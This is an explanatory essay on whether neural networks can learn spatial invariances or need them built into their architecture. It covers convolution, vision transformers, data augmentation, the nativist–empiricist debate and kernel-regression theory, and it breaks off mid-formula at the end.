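# Can neural networks learn spatial invariances, or must they be built in?

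## What spatial invariance is and where it can come from

A visual system has spatial invariance if its answer about an object stays the same when the object moves, turns or comes closer. People have it to a high degree and can recognize a chair from across the room or from behind. Engineers want it in artificial neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (weights) that a training procedure sets by working through examples. Researchers disagree about whether the designer has to build spatial invariance into the network's wiring or a general-purpose network can learn it from enough varied examples.

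The task is hard because the same object can produce very different images. A small movement can change nearly every light intensity that a camera or an eye records in the region the object covers. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, pointed out that a single object can cast infinitely many images on the retina as its position, size, pose, lighting and background vary, so in effect nobody sees the same retinal image twice. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, made the same point by imagining a world in which each object always evokes the same retinal pattern. In that world, an engineer could identify an almost unlimited number of objects directly from their patterns. In the real world, a system has to treat a vast range of patterns as the same object. It also has to distinguish them from the patterns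 of every other object, because a system that labelled everything "chair" would be perfectly invariant but useless for recognition.

### Invariance, equivariance and groups

Write x for an image, g for a transformation such as a shift of three pixels to the right, and f for the function that a network computes. The function is invariant to g if, for every image x,

f(gx) = f(x).

It is equivariant if

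f(gx) = g′f(x),

where g′ is the change in the output that corresponds to g. If the output is itself a map of the image, g′ can be the same shift as g. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, treat invariance as the special case in which g′ does nothing. King, Mixon and colleagues (2026), in *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks*, illustrate equivariance with the centre of a handwritten digit. When the digit moves, its centre moves along with it, whereas its label should stay put.

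A symmetry group is a set of transformations that leave the right answer unchanged or change it in a known way. Applying two of them in turn must give another member of the set, how successive steps are grouped must not matter, one member must leave everything as it is, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. All rotations of the plane form a group, and so do all shifts.

Whether a transformation is a symmetry depends on the task. In an example from King and colleagues, a handwritten 6 is still a 6 when tilted slightly, but reads as a 9 after half a turn. They also study tropical cyclones, where a storm's orientation helps predict whether it will intensify. Small rotations on their own do not form a group, because they can add up to large ones. Eighteen turns of 10° make half a turn, so a network exactly invariant to a 10° turn would confuse 6 and 9. For tasks like these, the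 designer wants an approximate invariance that weakens as the rotation grows.

*Training or Architecture?* (2021) defines the orbit of an image as the set of all versions of it that a group of transformations produces. A function is invariant exactly when it is constant on every orbit. DiCarlo and Cox use a related but wider notion, the object manifold, which contains every image an object can produce, including those that differ in pose and lighting. They treat each image as a point in a space with one axis for each of the roughly one million nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye. One object's images form a curved surface in that space, and the surfaces of two faces are tangled together like crumpled sheets of paper. Recognition then amounts to re-describing the images until a simple boundary can separate the surfaces.

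### Changes in the image and changes in depth

Shifts, rotations in the plane of the picture and changes of scale act on the image itself. One can compute the new image from the pixels and the transformation, except for what enters or leaves at the borders and some blur from resampling. Rotation in depth differs because it can reveal parts of an object that the image does not show. No rule that takes only a photograph of the front of a chair as input can produce the rear view. Cohen and Welling (2014), in *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations*, concluded that one cannot assign each three-dimensional motion a matching operation on images, because a motion can bring entirely new structures into view. Three-dimensional rotations still form a group, but they act on the scene, and the image is only a projection of it.

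The two cases overlap for small patches of surface. According to *Covariance properties under natural image transformations for the generalised Gaussian derivative model*, a change of distance acts to a first approximation as a uniform scaling, and a change of viewing direction as a local affine deformation, which is a stretch combined with a skew. The approximation works only for a patch that stays visible, so it does not cover hidden surfaces such as the back of the chair.

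Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2015), in *The Invariance Hypothesis Implies Domain-Specific Regions in Visual Cortex*, drew a consequence for learning. Suppose a system compares an image x with a stored template t by multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up the products. Comparing a shifted image with the template gives the same number as comparing the original image with the template shifted back:

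⟨gx, t⟩ = ⟨x, g⁻¹t⟩.

A system that has stored shifted versions of almost any template can therefore recognise a new object wherever it appears in an image, even if the template looks nothing like the object. This does not work for rotation in depth, because the way the image changes depends on the object's three-dimensional shape. Leibo and colleagues inferred that invariance to rotation in depth can only be approximate, and that it transfers from familiar objects to new ones only if their shapes are similar, as those of faces are.

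### A five-pixel example

The definitions are easy to check on a strip of five pixels joined into a ring, so that a pattern that leaves on the right comes back on the left. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) uses the same wrap-around convention for full images. The ring's five shifts, including the shift by zero, form a group. Shifting by two and then by four is the same as shifting by one, and shifting by three undoes a shift by two.

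A filter with weights 2 and 1, applied to the pattern 0 2 1 0 0, computes twice the pixel at each position plus the pixel to its right. In a fully connected layer, by comparison, each unit has its own weight for every pixel. A layer of five units could have the arbitrary weights (1, 0, 2, 0, 1), (0, 3, 1, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0, 2), with one row for each unit.

| | Strip | Filter responses | Their sum | Fully connected responses | Their sum |
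|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 0 2 1 0 0 | 2 5 2 0 0 | 9 | 2 7 2 1 2 | 14 |
| Pattern shifted by one | 0 0 2 1 0 | 0 2 5 2 0 | 9 | 4 3 0 4 0 | 11 |

The filter's responses to the shifted pattern are its original responses moved one place to the right, so the filter is equivariant. The responses sum to 9 both times, so their sum is invariant. The fully connected layer has neither property. Moving its original responses, 2 7 2 1 2, one place to the right gives 2 2 7 2 1, but the layer returns different numbers for the shifted pattern, and their sum falls from 14 to 11.

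A sum of plain filter responses is invariant to shifts, but it measures only total brightness. The mirror-image pattern 0 1 2 0 0 therefore also gives a sum of 9, as does any strip whose pixels add up to 3. Taking the largest response instead gives 5 for the pattern and 4 for its mirror image, and this number also stays the same under every shift. To preserve more than total brightness, practical networks apply some kind of nonlinear step before they discard position.

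*From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, derives the sliding filter from equivariance. A linear layer that is equivariant to shifts must be a sliding filter, wide or narrow. For example, a linear layer from five pixels to five responses is a table of 25 weights. If the input is a single bright pixel at position k, the responses are the kth column of the table. Under equivariance, moving the bright pixel one step moves the responses one step too, so each column must be a shifted copy of the one before it. One column therefore determines the whole table, and only 5 of the 25 weights are free. If each response may depend only on a pixel and its right-hand neighbour, only 2 are free.

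A more general method, which works for any function and any finite group, is to apply the function to every member of the orbit and add up the results. Transforming the input beforehand only changes the order of the terms, so the sum stays the same. For example, the first unit of the fully connected layer above gives 2, 4, 1, 3 and 2 on the five shifted copies of the pattern, and these add up to 12 whichever copy is the input. The drawback is the amount of computation, since a full image has as many wrap-around shifts as it has pixels and the network would have to process every one of them.

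### What three kinds of network build in

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) stacks fully connected layers with simple nonlinear functions between them. It receives an image as a list of numbers, and its design doesn't encode which pixels are adjacent. If the pixels of every training and test image were scrambled in the same way, an MLP would learn as well as before, although people could no longer recognise the images.

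A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position, which builds in two separable assumptions. Weight sharing assumes that a feature such as an edge has the same meaning wherever it appears. Locality assumes that a unit in an early layer needs only a small neighbourhood of pixels. For an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and a layer of equal size, *Dive into Deep Learning* counts 10¹² weights if every unit connects to every pixel, about 4 million if all positions share their weights, and 121 if each unit also looks only at a window of 11 by 11 pixels. Stacked layers combine local responses into larger patterns, and a final averaging over all positions removes the location. This averaging makes the network invariant to shifts, as *Symmetry-aware Neural Architecture for Embodied Visual Navigation* (2021) notes, but its convolution layers are not equivariant to rotation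 or scaling. In practice, even the shift invariance is inexact, because real images have borders and because most CNNs reduce the resolution of their feature maps between layers, which causes errors known as aliasing.

A second symmetry, rotation by quarter turns, can be added by applying four copies of each filter, each a quarter turn from the last. Dive into Deep Learning sets this solution as an exercise. When the image makes a quarter turn, the four response maps turn too and swap places in a fixed cycle, so the layer is equivariant and its responses still show which way an edge runs. This is better than requiring every filter to look the same after a quarter turn, which would leave a 3 by 3 filter with only three free values (centre, edges and corners) and unable to distinguish a vertical edge from a horizontal one.

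A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector using one shared set of weights. Every patch then exchanges information with every other through attention, which mixes the vectors in proportions computed from their contents. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a small transformer for three-dimensional point clouds that has no position codes, which are signals that mark where each input belongs. Such a network is equivariant to permutations by construction, so reordering its inputs reorders its outputs in the same way. Applied to an image, it would treat a face and the same face with its patches shuffled as the same collection of parts. Designers of ViTs therefore add a position code to each patch. Attention is not biased towards nearby patches, so a ViT has much less built-in spatial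 structure than a CNN, but it has some, because each patch groups neighbouring pixels and the shared weights treat every patch alike. Shifting the image by exactly one patch width moves the contents of each patch to the next position, while shifting it by a single pixel changes the contents of every patch.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Suppose a learner is trained on the pattern 0 2 1 0 0 and two of its shifted copies, all labelled "yes", and on some unrelated strips labelled "no". One function returns "yes" for all five positions of the pattern. Another returns "yes" for the three positions in the training set and "no" for the other two. Both fit the data without error, so the data give no reason to choose one over the other. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to one generalisation rather than another that fits the training data equally well. Without it, a learner would have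 no basis for labelling a strip it had not seen, a point that the no-free-lunch theorem formalises.

LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) argued in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* that no learning technique can succeed without at least a little prior knowledge about the task. But their main message was that better recognition systems come from relying more on automatic learning and less on hand-designed rules. The CNN they presented for reading handwriting was a compromise in which the designer chooses the local connections and the constraints on the weights, and the network learns the filters during training.

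Some inductive biases have nothing to do with space, and these can work against shift invariance. Suppose a learner tends to give the same label to strips with similar pixel values. The sum of squared differences between the pattern 0 2 1 0 0 and a copy shifted one pixel to the right, 0 0 2 1 0, is 6. Between the pattern and its mirror image, 0 1 2 0 0, it is 2. If the original pattern is labeled "yes", this learner is therefore more likely to extend that label to the mirror image than to the shifted copy.

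A bias also doesn't have to rule anything out. Some setting of an MLP's 25 weights reproduces the two-weight filter exactly, but unlike a CNN, the MLP has nothing in its wiring that steers training toward such a setting. Arguments about learned invariance are mostly about what training finds, and rarely about what a network could represent.

### Where spatial knowledge can enter

The designer can build the symmetry into the architecture. It then holds for every setting of the weights, including the random one before training. King and colleagues list the advantages: training has fewer possibilities to search and may need less data, shared weights let the network carry more information for the same number of parameters, and robustness extends to every transformation in the group. However, the designer has to know the symmetry in advance, as Perin and Deny (2024) observe in *On the Ability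 of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*. Santos-Escriche and colleagues add that exact equivariance can be too strict where noise or coarse sampling makes the symmetry in the data only approximate.

Data augmentation leaves the network unchanged and adds transformed copies of the examples to the training set. For the handwritten 6, the designer adds slightly tilted and slanted 6s with the same label. The method is easy to apply, and it covers changes that no group describes, such as elastic distortion, or cropping, which is irreversible. But a training run includes only finitely many copies, so the resulting invariance is approximate. The designer must also still choose the transformations, much as the designer of a symmetric architecture does.

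Knowledge can also enter through the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes. A common approach adds a penalty for the difference between f(gx) and f(x) to the ordinary error. Self-supervised methods, which need no labels, often train two identical copies of a network to produce matching outputs for two altered versions of the same image. Santos-Escriche and colleagues used the difference only to measure invariance. They trained their transformer on the classification task alone and tracked how invariant it became by comparing its predictions for original and transformed inputs.

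Finally, a network may learn an invariance from data that no designer has transformed. A large collection of photographs shows chairs at many positions and sizes. Video offers more information, since successive frames usually show the same object from slightly different views. DiCarlo and colleagues describe this closeness in time as an implicit form of instruction, and they report evidence that the primate visual system uses it. A computer model called VisNet also learns from closeness in time. *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain* describes an experiment in which VisNet learned to tell four flags apart however the wind deformed them, provided that the different shapes of each flag appeared in close succession during training. The model had no formula for how cloth bends, but its learning rule assumed that views close together in time show the same object.

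### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Invariance that comes from examples may not extend beyond them. Test data are in distribution if they are of a kind that the training data contained, and out of distribution otherwise. *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision* makes a related distinction between example-based invariance, which covers familiar objects already seen from several viewpoints, and intrinsic invariance, which is part of the underlying representation and applies even to a new face seen only once. Example-based invariance is computationally trivial for any system with enough memory and data. Intrinsic invariance may be hardwired or learned during development, so finding it in an animal or a network does not show where it came from.

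Researchers running an out-of-distribution test have to specify what they withheld from training, and they have withheld different things. Perin and Deny rotated handwritten digits to a set of evenly spaced angles, removed the upright images of one digit from the training set, and tested the networks on those images. The networks had seen every other digit upright and the chosen digit at every other angle. Perin and Deny compare this to a child who handles toys from all sides but sees heavy furniture from only a few. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained networks on small transformations and tested them on a separate range of larger ones. The first test requires a network to carry a pose over from one class to another, the second requires it to extend a transformation beyond the range seen in training, and a network could do either without the other.

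### Three meanings of "from first principles"

The question whether a network can learn spatial invariance from first principles has three readings, and they are three different questions.

On the strictest reading of "learn", the learner receives no spatial assumption through its architecture, augmentation, objective or choice of data. An MLP trained on labelled photographs, without transformed copies, comes close. Like every learner, it has an inductive bias, but not one about space. However, people tend to photograph objects in the middle of the frame and the right way up, so the data still reflects their spatial habits.

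In a weaker sense, an invariance counts as learned as long as the architecture contains no spatial assumption. An MLP trained on thousands of shifted copies of each image meets this condition, even though its designer specified every shift. A ViT meets it only partly, because dividing the image into patches is a spatial assumption.

The remaining reading allows structure in the architecture but requires that the designer not specify the transformation. Perin and Deny study the question in this sense, using data with symmetries that neither an equivariant architecture nor systematic augmentation supplies. Under this reading, the answer for a single network can differ between transformations. If a CNN learned from ordinary photographs to recognise objects at any tilt, it would have learned rotation invariance, but its invariance to shifts would still come largely from its designer.

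Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. If an MLP recognises digits anywhere in the image after training on shifted copies, the architecture needed no spatial assumption for that task. Finding out whether the network could have discovered shifts without being shown them systematically requires an experiment without the shifted copies.

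## The dispute between nativists and empiricists

The disagreement over spatial invariance is part of a much older one about minds. Nativists hold that a mind needs a good deal of specialised structure before experience can teach it much, while empiricists hold that a few general-purpose mechanisms can acquire nearly everything else from experience. In October 2017 the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a debate on the same question about machines, titled *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* In a machine, "innate" means in place before training starts. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that learning systems would stay limited without much more innate machinery. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, argued that general mechanisms for learning would matter most.

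### The nativist case

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e).

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have r and k at zero and a close to zero, since its only innate algorithm might be a rule for adjusting weights after success or failure. Everything else would come from experience. Marcus uses the formula to distinguish the places where a designer can put prior knowledge, and never calculates anything with it.

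For the debate he listed ten things he thought an AI system should start with: representations of objects; structured, algebra-like representations; operations over variables; the distinction between a type and its individual instances; a capacity to represent sets, locations, paths, obstacles and lasting individuals; a way to represent what objects can be used for; contiguity in space and time; causality; translation invariance (invariance to shifts); and the weighing of costs against benefits. A CNN builds in one of these, translation invariance.

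Marcus's main case study is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind described in 2017 as having started *tabula rasa* and learned by playing against itself. Marcus notes that its engineers had supplied the rules, a representation of the board, Monte Carlo tree search for looking ahead, convolutional layers, and a procedure that exploits the board's rotations and reflections. DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had started with less. It was given the screen's pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, but no tree search. Marcus infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the extra innate structure. He assumes that the Atari program would have failed at Go, which he thought likely but could not show. A prior is an assumption that a learner has before it sees any data, and Marcus calls convolution "the prior that has made the field of deep learning work".

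In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that evolution produced most of animals' early competence and that the genome stores it as rules for wiring the brain. One network that answered questions about images trained on more than 10⁷ labelled examples. A year lasts on the order of 10⁷ seconds, so a child would have to ask about one question a second, day and night, for a year to collect as many labels. Children also receive a great deal of unlabelled input, and Zador allows that some undiscovered algorithm might exploit it. But many animals function well after 10⁶ or 10⁵ seconds of life (about twelve days or a little over one day), and spiders hunt from birth.

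Natural selection would favour such an arrangement. Zador compares two species that end up equally capable, one born with 98% of its adult performance and the other with 50%. The first has more surviving young and shorter generations, so it outcompetes the second. If the environment changes within a lifetime, however, learning may achieve better performance than instinct can, and the best strategy is a mixture of the two. For example, young rats form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, so the capacity to make maps appears to be innate, but the map's contents depend on the place.

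The genome cannot list a brain's connections one by one, so it must hold compact rules instead. A fully connected network of N neurons has N² connections, and *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the genome's capacity is orders of magnitude below what an arbitrary brain circuit would require. A convolutional layer also follows a compact rule, "apply this small filter everywhere", which cut 25 weights to 2 on the five-pixel ring. A genome could therefore plausibly specify this kind of structure. Still, most of Zador's examples are whole behaviours such as hunting and burrowing, and they do not show that any animal inherits an invariance to shifts or turns.

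### The case for learning

Marcus reports that when the philosopher David Chalmers, who moderated the debate, asked LeCun about the ten elements, LeCun answered that none of them had to be innate. Marcus found this odd because LeCun is best known for building translation invariance into networks and had written in 1989 that good generalisation on real problems requires some prior knowledge about the task. But the two statements are compatible, because a designer can find convolution very useful and still think that a network could do without it.

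In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun recalls working for years on systems that predict what will happen next in a video. He hoped that such a system would learn on its own that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently. To predict well what a camera will see as it moves around a chair, for example, a system must in some way capture how hidden parts come into view.

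Video turned out to be much harder than text, because nobody can predict every pixel. LeCun's current approach, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains one network to turn the input into an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable details, and another to make predictions within that representation. The first network can ignore its input and always give the same output, which makes prediction trivial and the representation perfectly invariant but useless. LeCun expects to need a few conceptual breakthroughs in how machines learn and plan, beyond giving existing methods more data and computing power, but he does not propose to build in a theory of space.

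The computer scientist Rich Sutton puts far more weight on scale. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues from the history of AI that methods which exploit growing computing power work best in the long run. In his account, building researchers' knowledge into a system always helps at first, but the approach later levels off and even holds back progress, and a rival approach based on search and learning overtakes it. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that researchers should build in only the methods by which a system can make discoveries, and leave out concepts such as space, objects and symmetries.

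Sutton's own account of vision does not quite fit that conclusion. He writes that the systems that replaced hand-designed features use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Those are spatial assumptions, so these systems kept some of what he wants to leave out. The history does support the weaker claim that computer vision improved as designers specified less.

### What the labels mean for machines

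The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks Marcus's formula misdescribes his opponents. In *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, a chapter of a 2023 book, he argues that John Locke's blank slate is blank only in that it contains no ideas. Locke and David Hume both took innate faculties such as memory and reflection for granted. Buckner calls their view "origin empiricism." It holds that the mind's simplest ideas come from the senses, but the machinery that works on them may be innate. Hardly any empiricist has claimed that the mind starts with no structure at all, since such a mind could learn nothing.

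On this view, the two camps differ over how many innate systems a mind needs and how specialised they are. Buckner contrasts a domain-specific detector, which responds only to flies and controls only the flick of a tongue, with a domain-general memory, which can store any experience. Long (2024), in *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, applies the same distinction to machines, calling a system nativist if it starts with domain-specific features and empiricist if it starts with only domain-general ones.

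Convolution is hard to place on this scale. Weight sharing and locality make it more specialised than a bare learning rule, but the same kind of layer works on photographs, Atari screens and Go boards, so it is far more general than a fly detector. A moderate empiricist could accept it, and a nativist could count it as a success. Marcus would not need to settle the matter, because in *5 myths about learning and innateness* (2022) he counts anyone who believes in some nontrivial innate machinery as a nativist, whether or not the machinery is domain-specific. By that definition, nearly everyone Buckner calls a moderate empiricist is a nativist.

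Buckner argues that the achievements of deep learning make moderate empiricism more plausible, while *Empiricism in the foundations of cognition* (2023) finds no strong encouragement for empiricism in the same debates. Part of such disagreement comes from conflating two questions. Long separates whether nativism is the only possible way to build human-level AI from whether it is the most practical way, and answers no to both for different reasons. Arguments that innate structure is necessary often start from how little data a child receives, but a machine may have far more. This difference also limits how far Zador's arithmetic applies to artificial networks. On the practical question, Long sees a trade-off and relies on Sutton's history to decide it.

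### Must something be innate?

The most general argument for innate structure has nothing to do with vision:

1. Averaged over all the ways the world could be, no learning algorithm predicts unseen cases better than any other.
2. A learner that does well in the actual world must therefore prefer some generalisations to others, and its preferences must suit that world.
3. It cannot have acquired all these preferences by learning, because it would have needed earlier ones to learn them.
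4. So some of them are innate.

The first premise is the no-free-lunch theorem, which Marcus cites from a 1996 paper by David Wolpert. The learner that saw a pattern at three positions on the five-pixel ring, always with the label "yes", shows why it holds. The labels at the two remaining positions could be yes and yes, yes and no, no and yes, or no and no. A learner that assumes shift invariance answers "yes" for both, so it gets 2, 1, 1 and 0 answers right in the four cases, an average of 1. Any other pair of answers also averages 1. Assuming shift invariance therefore helps only if position makes no difference in the actual world.

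Marcus uses the theorem to show that *a* in his formula cannot be zero, and in his 2022 essay he adds the regress in the third premise. LeCun also accepts the theorem, and takes it to mean that no intelligence, including human intelligence, can be completely general.

So the argument shows that a learner needs some built-in bias, but not that the bias must be spatial. Marcus quotes an email in which the computer scientist Pedro Domingos says the assumption behind neural networks is continuity, which roughly means that similar inputs get similar outputs. An MLP has that bias, so it meets the requirement without any spatial assumption. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) argues similarly that whether language models' need for built-in biases counts against empiricism depends on the kind of empiricism. To conclude that spatial structure must be built in, a nativist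 has to add that no general bias would find it in the available data. The theorem doesn't support that claim, because it averages over all possible worlds and the dispute concerns only this one.

### What the success of convolution proves

Another argument starts from what worked:

1. The networks that first made deep learning succeed at recognising photographs had convolution built in.
2. They owed their success to it.
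3. Any system that is to see as well must have whatever they owed their success to.
4. So vision needs innate spatial structure.

Marcus argues for the first two steps but is more cautious about the third, and admits that nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of innate knowledge that help across many problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He calls it pedantic to make a network learn that objects can appear anywhere in the frame, and expects that doing so would multiply the computation by many orders of magnitude.

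The third step has since failed. Vision transformers, which need no convolutional layers beyond the step that cuts the image into patches, matched CNNs at recognising photographs once they had enough training data. This is a counterexample to the claim of necessity, but it shows only that vision can do without stacks of small sliding filters, because a vision transformer's patches and shared weights are themselves spatial assumptions. The need for enough training data is also consistent with Brooks's objection, which was about the resources that learning requires.

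### Go without convolution

Many patterns of stones in Go have roughly the same prospects wherever they occur on the board, apart from the effects of edges and nearby groups, so a program benefits from recognising them in any location. In his discussion of AlphaGo Zero, Marcus wrote that he would be astonished if DeepMind could make a version that played as well, after comparable training time, without "convolution or something doing similar work".

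The first serious test supported his view. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested whether convolution caused a weakness that many Go programs share. They took a training recipe similar to that of KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, replaced its CNN with a vision transformer, and trained it only on games played by transformers. Their strongest network had 16 layers and took 563 GPU-days to train. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players when it used 32,768 search steps per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. But it was slower to train than a CNN and weaker for the same amount of computing during play.

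KataGo has since begun to move from convolutional networks to transformers. In July 2026 its developers released their first transformer models and described them as "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models". In August they began switching the program's self-play, the games from which it learns, to transformers. In September they reported that training problems were probably still holding the new networks back. Among networks with reliable scores, the project's highest-rated is now one labelled "tf3", evidently a transformer. The ratings compare networks at equal numbers of search steps, which favours large, slow ones, but the developers' claim of greater efficiency also supports the transformers.

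Marcus's prediction therefore now looks wrong about which programs would play best, but it is less clearly wrong as he worded it. The project had been collecting games since November 2020, and its self-play moved to transformers only in August 2026, so the first transformers could learn from years of games played by CNNs. In the experiment by Tseng and colleagues, which did not give transformers CNN games to learn from, the CNN was ahead.

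Marcus also qualified his claim with the phrase "something doing similar work", which makes it harder to refute. A transformer that treats each point of the board as a separate input applies the same weights at every point. If its position code records how far apart two points are rather than where each one lies, it can recognise a pattern anywhere on the board, much as a sliding filter does. A harder test of his idea would train a network with no sharing of weights between positions, such as an MLP, from scratch on the same budget as a CNN.

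Chess has gone through a similar change. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which CNNs played better than vision transformers with the same compute during play. In *Chessformer*, Monroe and colleagues (2026) then used a transformer to add more than 100 Elo points to Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source program. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%. They credit the gains to matching the network's inputs, positional encoding and outputs to the structure of the game, with one input for each square of the board. The result is therefore evidence for transformers over convolution, but gives little support for leaving out spatial structure.

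### Whether augmentation counts as built-in knowledge

Empiricists have an argument from success too:

1. A network with no built-in invariance to rotation can become invariant after training on rotated copies of its examples.
2. Nothing in its architecture refers to rotation.
3. Whatever a trained network does that its architecture did not guarantee, it has learned.
4. So rotation invariance can be learned and does not have to be innate.

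Critics answer that the designer chose the rotations. Brooks makes this objection in discussing colour. A network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. People avoid this error because they know that stop signs are red. Huge training sets made for the purpose might prevent such errors, but Brooks thinks they would build in knowledge just as much as a hand-designed stage for colour would. He calls this "sleight of hand" because it moves the human work elsewhere.

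AlphaGo Zero is a simple case because so little knowledge is in question. A square board has eight symmetries: four rotations, each with or without a reflection. An engineer can build a network that respects all eight, or show an ordinary network positions in all eight orientations. Either way, the engineer supplies the symmetries. DeepMind left this procedure out for chess, where pawns advance in only one direction and a position rotated by a quarter turn would make no sense. As Marcus points out, people presumably made that decision, not the program.

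The objection is right about where the knowledge comes from, but augmentation doesn't build in the symmetry itself. The same list guarantees the symmetry when it is built into the architecture. In the data it only provides examples, and what the network learns from them may or may not extend to an object it never saw rotated.

The objection largely does not apply to learning from video, as LeCun proposes, because the new views come from the world, although people still decide what to film and how.

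Some empiricists go further and count evolution as a kind of learning, which would mean that even a newborn's wiring came from experience. Marcus objects that this only redefines the word "learning". If every change over time counts, he says, then rock formations have learned their shapes too. He sees evolution as a way to build machinery that contains prior knowledge. Long nevertheless finds evolution a compelling argument against nativism. One version of the argument is that evolution started with no knowledge of objects or space and still produced minds that have it, so such minds can arise without that knowledge at the start. This shows only what is possible in principle, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error.

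### What each side expects

Both camps should expect a network with the right built-in symmetry to do better when examples are few, since Sutton himself says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. They disagree about how much data and computation a general network needs to catch up. Brooks expects the amount to be enormous, whereas Sutton expects falling computing costs to make it affordable.

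The format of the data can also change how much of it a network needs. In a 2026 post, a computer vision laboratory at Brown University notes that models that generate 3D objects train on fewer than a million examples, and that some methods for reconstructing 3D scenes use 8 to 20 million pairs of images and point clouds. The laboratory calls for more measurement before drawing firm conclusions about efficiency. If the pattern holds, both sides can cite it as support. The networks learn from data, but someone chose to represent the world in three dimensions, and that choice belongs under r in Marcus's formula.

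Scaling should separate the two positions more clearly. If Sutton is right, built-in symmetry helps less as data and computing grow, and eventually becomes a handicap because the designer's assumptions are only approximately true. Nativists expect some of the advantage to last. Zador doubted in 2019 that larger versions of existing methods would reach even the abilities of a mouse, and Marcus expects many problems to stay out of practical reach without the right starting point. The results would favour Sutton if the gap between networks with and without built-in symmetry closes steadily as both grow, and Marcus and Zador if it levels off above zero.

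Nativists expect a learned invariance to fade for poses outside the range of the training examples, while a built-in one extends to every transformation in its group. Empiricists expect sufficiently varied experience to produce a general rule that also covers new objects and new angles. LeCun, however, says that current language models can look brilliant and then fail at something basic because their training did not include a particular version of the question.

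Rotation in depth is the hardest case for both sides. Convolution does not make a network invariant to it, and no operation on the pixels alone can reveal the back of a chair, so nativists have to propose a richer built-in structure. Marcus suggests innate "geometric primitives" for understanding three-dimensional scenes. LeCun hopes that a network trained on enough examples of turning objects will be able to predict how an unfamiliar one looks from behind.

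## What theorems say a built-in symmetry is worth

Mathematicians have worked out, for some simple learners, how much a built-in symmetry helps and how long the benefit lasts. Most of their results concern kernel regression, a method that is simple enough to analyse and that very wide neural networks come to resemble.

### Prediction by weighted similarity

Kernel regression predicts the label of a new image from its similarity to each training image. The designer chooses a function K, the kernel, that scores how similar two images are. The prediction for a new image x is a weighted sum over the n training images:

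f(x) = a₁K(x₁, x) + … + aₙK(xₙ, x).

Training determines only the weights a₁ to aₙ. Kernel ridge regression, the usual version, sets them to minimise the squared error on the training labels plus a penalty on complicated functions. A single formula gives the solution, a = (**K** + nηI)⁻¹y, where **K** is the table of similarities between training images, y the list of labels, I the identity matrix and η the strength of the penalty.

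The five-pixel ring shows how invariance changes a kernel. One simple kernel computes the similarity of two strips by multiplying them pixel by pixel, adding up the products and cubing the sum. The pattern 0 2 1 0 0 then scores 125 with itself, 64 with its mirror image and only 8 with a copy shifted by one pixel, so under this kernel too, the mirror image counts as more similar than the shifted copy. Averaging the score over all five shifts of one strip builds in shift invariance. The pattern now scores 28.2 with itself and with every shifted copy, and 25.8 with the mirror image.

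Training gives a neural network something like a kernel, although the network has no explicit one. A training step that changes the output for one image also changes the output for others. The size of this effect depends on how much the two outputs are sensitive to the same weights. Multiplying the two sensitivities for each weight and adding up the products gives a similarity score, the neural tangent kernel. In a very wide network, each weight needs to change only slightly to fit the data, so the scores hardly change during training and the network ends up close to a kernel regression. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, point out that for a fully connected network this kernel depends only on the inner product of the two images. For a simple CNN that averages over all positions, it is a shift-averaged kernel like the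 one on the ring.

### What averaging removes

Averaging any predictor f over the orbit of its input, like the summing on the ring, makes it invariant. In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) split f into this average and a remainder that averages to zero on every orbit. They showed that if the true function is invariant and every transformed version of an image is as common as the original, averaging lowers the expected squared error by exactly the mean square of the remainder.

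Suppose the right answer for an image is 1, and a predictor gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8 for its four quarter-turns. The squared errors average 0.125. Averaging the four outputs gives a prediction of 0.7 for every quarter-turn, with a squared error of 0.09. The difference, 0.035, is the variance of the four outputs.

For linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the pixels, Elesedy and Zaidi also computed the expected gain. They assumed independent Gaussian pixels, and label noise with variance σ². With d pixels and more than d + 1 training images, the gain is

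σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1),

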